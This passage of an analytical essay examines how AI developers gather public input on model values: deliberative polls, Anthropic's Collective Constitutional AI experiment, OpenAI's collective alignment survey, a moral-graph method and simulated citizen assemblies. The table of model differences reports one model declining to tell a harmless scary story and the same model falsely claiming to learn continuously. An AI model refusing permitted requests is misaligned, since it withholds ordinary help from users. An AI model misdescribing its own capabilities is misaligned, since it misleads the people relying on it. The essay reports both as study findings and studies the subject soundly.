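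*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) refers to other Deliberative Polls on AI, including one in which high-school students discussed rules and penalties for using it at school. *Knowledge and Support for AI in the Public Sector* reports another, held in Norway with a control group. Participants considered using AI to decide where refugees should live, which unemployed people should get help finding work, and who should get parole. They became more supportive of using AI in such decisions after learning about the cases. This resembles a familiar pattern in Deliberative Polls, in which the average opinion moves as people learn more, but it doesn't show which moral weights the AI should use.

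*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes another use for these results, as a standard for judging how chatbots influence their users. People often regard the opinion changes in a Deliberative Poll as beneficial, so researchers can check whether a chatbot moves its users in a similar direction. This would at least distinguish a chatbot that informs people from one that pushes them the other way. But if poll participants later return to their original opinions, a chatbot that keeps its users for years at the views participants held after the weekend has a different effect from deliberation.

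### The cost, and the comparison that is missing

Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls offer only broad indicators of how the public might judge proposals for regulating AI. Deliberation offers more but takes far more time. The sessions in Dallas lasted at least 15 hours, so 523 people spent about 7,800 hours on 47 proposals, or 167 hours per proposal, not counting travel, moderators and experts. The 289 people in the kidney-exchange survey spent a total of about 34 hours on 28 pairs of patients. Deliberation can also be held online, as in the 2021 edition of America in One Room, where more than 900 people discussed climate and energy. This avoids travel but doesn't reduce the hours people need to listen to each other.

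No one yet knows whether the extra time makes moral weights more stable. Druckman's experiment compared framing effects after discussion with those in ordinary questioning. The America in One Room follow-ups compared people who deliberated with a control group over several months, and Weidinger and colleagues tested whether people kept a principle that worked against their own interests. None of these studies measured the kind of weight used in a kidney model. No trial seems to have asked people to choose between patients, let a random half deliberate, and then repeated the questions months later in new words.

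Such a trial would have to be large. The average framing effect in published experiments is a gap of about 22 points between two wordings. If deliberation halved this gap, researchers would need about 630 people for each wording in both the deliberating and the control group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. About 1,260 people would therefore have to deliberate, more than twice as many as met in Dallas, before any adjustment for people influencing others in their discussion group.

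## Public consultations by AI developers

AI developers have consulted the public without waiting for such a trial. Meta used its forums to get advice on individual product proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI went further and turned people's answers into written rules for a model. Outsiders can therefore trace a moral judgment from the survey to the system and see who changed it.

### A constitution written by the public

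Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a training method called Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses them to choose the better of two answers, whereas in RLHF human raters choose. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, got the principles from the public instead.

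The sample of 1,002 American adults matched the population on age, gender, income and region. All had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family. The team added this filter because pilot runs without it had produced poor data, but it excluded people who knew little about chatbots.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Staff started the list with 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model, unlike many of today's AI agents, had no means of reporting anything.

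Software sorted the voters by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to more than the stated sample.) Each statement then got a score:

group-aware consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates favours statements with even support. If 90% of the larger group and 78% of the smaller one agree, the score is 0.70. If 85.5% of each group agrees, the score is 0.73, although slightly fewer people agree overall.

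*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process for still being a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers this criticism, but it protects a minority only if the software puts that minority in its own group. Suppose a tenth of the voters reject a statement that everyone else accepts. If these voters form one of the two groups, the score is 0. If they are spread evenly across both groups, the score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the statement easily gets in.

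Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no natural cut-off for selecting public statements. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95 ideas, which put the threshold at 0.723. The median score was 0.70, so a fair number of statements were probably close to the threshold. If votes had been spread evenly, each statement would have received about 139, and a score near the threshold would have had a margin of error of roughly ±0.11 from chance alone. A second sample might therefore have admitted a noticeably different set of borderline statements. Huang and colleagues report no second round of voting, with either new or the same participants.

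### How merging statements sets their weight

Three members of the team merged similar statements and settled their disagreements by consensus. They reworded the resulting statements as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The finished constitution had 75 principles.

The merging matters because the team did not weight the principles by importance or by votes. The principle "Choose the response that is more convenient" counted as much as the one against torture, slavery and cruelty. Ten statements about objectivity became four principles, or 5% of the list, but would have made up 12% if left separate. The team had a good reason to merge them, since several people may have submitted the same idea without seeing each other's. But the number of principles on a subject then depends on how finely the staff divide it, which participants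 did not vote on.

Two of the original 21 statements contradicted each other. One was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the team dropped both. Keeping only what every group accepts tends to discard the questions on which people disagree, which are often the ones for which a system needs a moral weight. Huang and colleagues concede that they left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve.

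### What changed in the model

The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

| Request | Model with the public constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the moon landing was faked | Denied it and explained the evidence | Declined to take a view |
| Whether to ban dogfights to the death | Supported a ban | Declined to give advice |
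| A very scary story about death | Declined | Told one |
| Whether it can learn new things | Claimed to learn continuously | Explained that its knowledge came from its initial training |

The refusal to tell a scary story fits a public principle that favours the "least scary" response. The claim to learn continuously fits another, favouring responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". People who voted for it presumably wanted the AI to actually improve rather than just claim to. Staff wrote many of the test prompts to bring out differences between the two models, so these examples don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

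The models scored almost the same on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. When human raters compared the models for harmlessness, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution led by 22 points on the Elo scale (a rescaled Bradley–Terry score), which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

A further test compared how the models and American political groups, from very conservative to very liberal, answered opinion polls. The public model resembled every group slightly less than the other model did, by 2 to 3 points, even though its constitution came from a representative sample of Americans. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. People may hold strong political views and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics. A developer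 therefore has to ask people directly how an AI should behave, rather than infer it from their own opinions.

None of these tests measured how closely the model followed any particular principle. *C3AI* (2025) lists this as a question researchers had yet to investigate. Without such a measure, nobody can tell whether replacing a few borderline principles would have noticeably changed the model.

### Rankings compared with OpenAI's Model Spec

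OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English.

Participants, who did not read the Spec, each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is debatable, and explained their choices. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated three of the answers to cover a range of realistic opinions. The fourth came from GPT-4o. A newer model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

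People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, random rankings would agree with people 50% of the time, and Keswani and colleagues' correction for chance would give a score of 0.6. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

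It is unclear how much of the other 20% reflects real disagreement. If participants accidentally reversed 10% of pairs, the observed 80% would correspond to a true agreement of 87.5%, by the same arithmetic as for other random errors. But OpenAI mentions no repeated prompts, so there is no way to estimate the real error rate. The Spec is also vague in places, and the ranking model may have misread it, which could have raised or lowered the figure. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. That could have raised the agreement without making the Spec itself closer to public opinion.

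### From rankings to new rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to notice an indirect hint of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. The second method wouldn't work with a million participants, however, because a researcher couldn't read all their answers.

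Both methods have to infer a general rule from judgments about particular answers. Someone who prefers a blunt reply about one conspiracy theory may not endorse bluntness about all of them. OpenAI recognises that the only way to be sure people support a proposed change is to ask them about it and its effects on the model, but it did not ask participants about the final proposals.

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and set aside the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It also says it is less likely to accept changes to rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, which developers and users cannot override.

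The company was cautious because the ranking task left out some risks. Participants could prefer a more permissive answer to one political request without considering what would happen if campaigns used the same permission to target millions of voters, and they could judge erotica without considering children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. These are good reasons not to copy the rankings straight into the Spec. However, political and sexual content were also among the subjects on which participants disagreed most with the Spec, so the company relied on its own judgment where the survey could have been most informative. A second survey that described these risks would have shown whether people still wanted the more permissive rule.

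### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object to any averaging of people's values. They argue that people's values change productively as they learn what matters to them, and that averaging discards this learning. On this view, some of the apparent instability in a survey is moral progress, and the task is to identify the direction of that progress.

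A study supported by an OpenAI programme on democratic input recruited 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three requests to a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, or one about the weapons of the rioters at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If a participant began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked what they paid attention to when making meaningful choices of their own. Each interview produced a card listing these considerations, such as whether the reply helps the girl find people with more life experience.

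GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a person moves from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three of these and judged whether the person had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that context. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the formula Google first used to rank web pages, to find the wisest values. Suppose participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. Counting the judgments in each value's favor gives A and D one each. PageRank also passes credit from each value to the one judged wiser. In a simplified version, every value starts with one point and passes its total on, so B has 1, A has 2 and D has 3. D ranks highest even if nobody compared it with B. This works only if people would put D above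 B, which they found plausible over one step but did not test over longer chains.

They report a promising result from the abortion scenario. Among the 60 participants who had had or considered an abortion, the most commonly expressed value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose to the top under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The method may therefore be able to find relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts. But the result concerns a single value, which only about 13 of the 60 expressed.

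A bigger worry is that the stories could sway participants as other framing effects do, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They could test for it by showing half of the participants a story in which the person changes in the opposite direction. If majorities approved of both changes, the arrow between the two values would reflect how the stories were written rather than a judgment about which value is wiser.

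In another test, participants chose values from other scenarios about as often as values from their own scenario (38.3% against 38.2%). The researchers take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. But their software had already picked out the cards most similar to each participant's own value, which could explain the result just as well.

The researchers went back to participants with the outcome, and 89% thought that their value had ended up in a fair position. They also repeated the Polis consultation on a new sample to compare how people felt about the two methods. Participants trusted the moral graph more and felt that it represented them better. Neither result shows whether the same people would draw the same arrows a week later. The researchers left training a model on the graph for future work.

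### Language models in place of citizens

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly instead of consulting people. They did this to replace preferences they had found in language models and considered undesirable, including the unequal valuation of lives that Khan and colleagues later re-examined.

For each question, the language model Llama 3.3 70B played an assembly of six Americans, whose age, gender, ethnicity, job, income, marital status and state came from census data. Each voted for one of two outcomes, and the split in votes became a training target for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. On 2,550 questions not used in training, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

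The researchers made several choices that affect what the simulated public wants. They assigned each citizen to the Democrats or the Republicans with equal probability, regardless of the person's other characteristics, so there were no independents. They also told the model not to assume that Democrats held far-left views or that Republicans held moderate ones, which could easily have moved the simulated public to the right.

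Six votes are a small sample, too. If 60% of the simulated public prefers one outcome, six voters will produce a majority for the other 18% of the time and a tie 28% of the time. Training on about 10,000 questions averages out much of this noise, but it can't remove a bias that all the simulated citizens share.

The six didn't discuss anything, so the procedure was closer to an opinion poll than an assembly. The 90.6% figure shows that one language model can learn another's answers, but no real Americans answered the questions for comparison. In the simulated debates about South Korea's reactors, every panel of AI agents ended up opposing the position most real participants took.

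Researchers can at least question a model again at almost no cost. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's preferences, when it wasn't playing a citizen, hardly changed with the language, spelling or phrasing of a question. The exceptions were close choices, as with the kidney patients. When GPT-4o had no strong preference, it often favoured the option labelled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B".

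### Advice or a vote

A developer has good reasons to keep a veto, since it is responsible for what its models do and a sample of 1,000 people may overlook a serious risk. People can have a claim to be heard without being entitled to have every proposal adopted. But if the developer decides after the survey which results to accept, it can cite agreement as support for its rules and dismiss disagreement as impractical. It could reduce this danger by announcing beforehand which rules are open to change and how much agreement a change requires. Anthropic's team set its criteria for moderating statements in advance. Both companies also published their data, so outsiders can test how much the results depend on a particular threshold or method.

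OpenAI treats public opinion as advice. It wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it wanted to consider much broader public input in future and was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In March 2026, it reported in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was putting resources into collective alignment and similar ways of hearing from the public, so that people keep control over how AI is used and shaped. It doesn't seem to have published a second round of the survey since.

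The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work.

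This arrangement gives no direct role to people affected by a model they don't use, such as patients whose hospital relies on it. Under the Spec, models should consider the circumstances of those affected and follow relevant social norms, so public attitudes can still influence a model's behaviour. But OpenAI decides how to word that requirement, and the model has to work out what the norms are. Developers also have little independent guidance on writing such documents, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026), so each company is largely free to decide how much a public survey should count.
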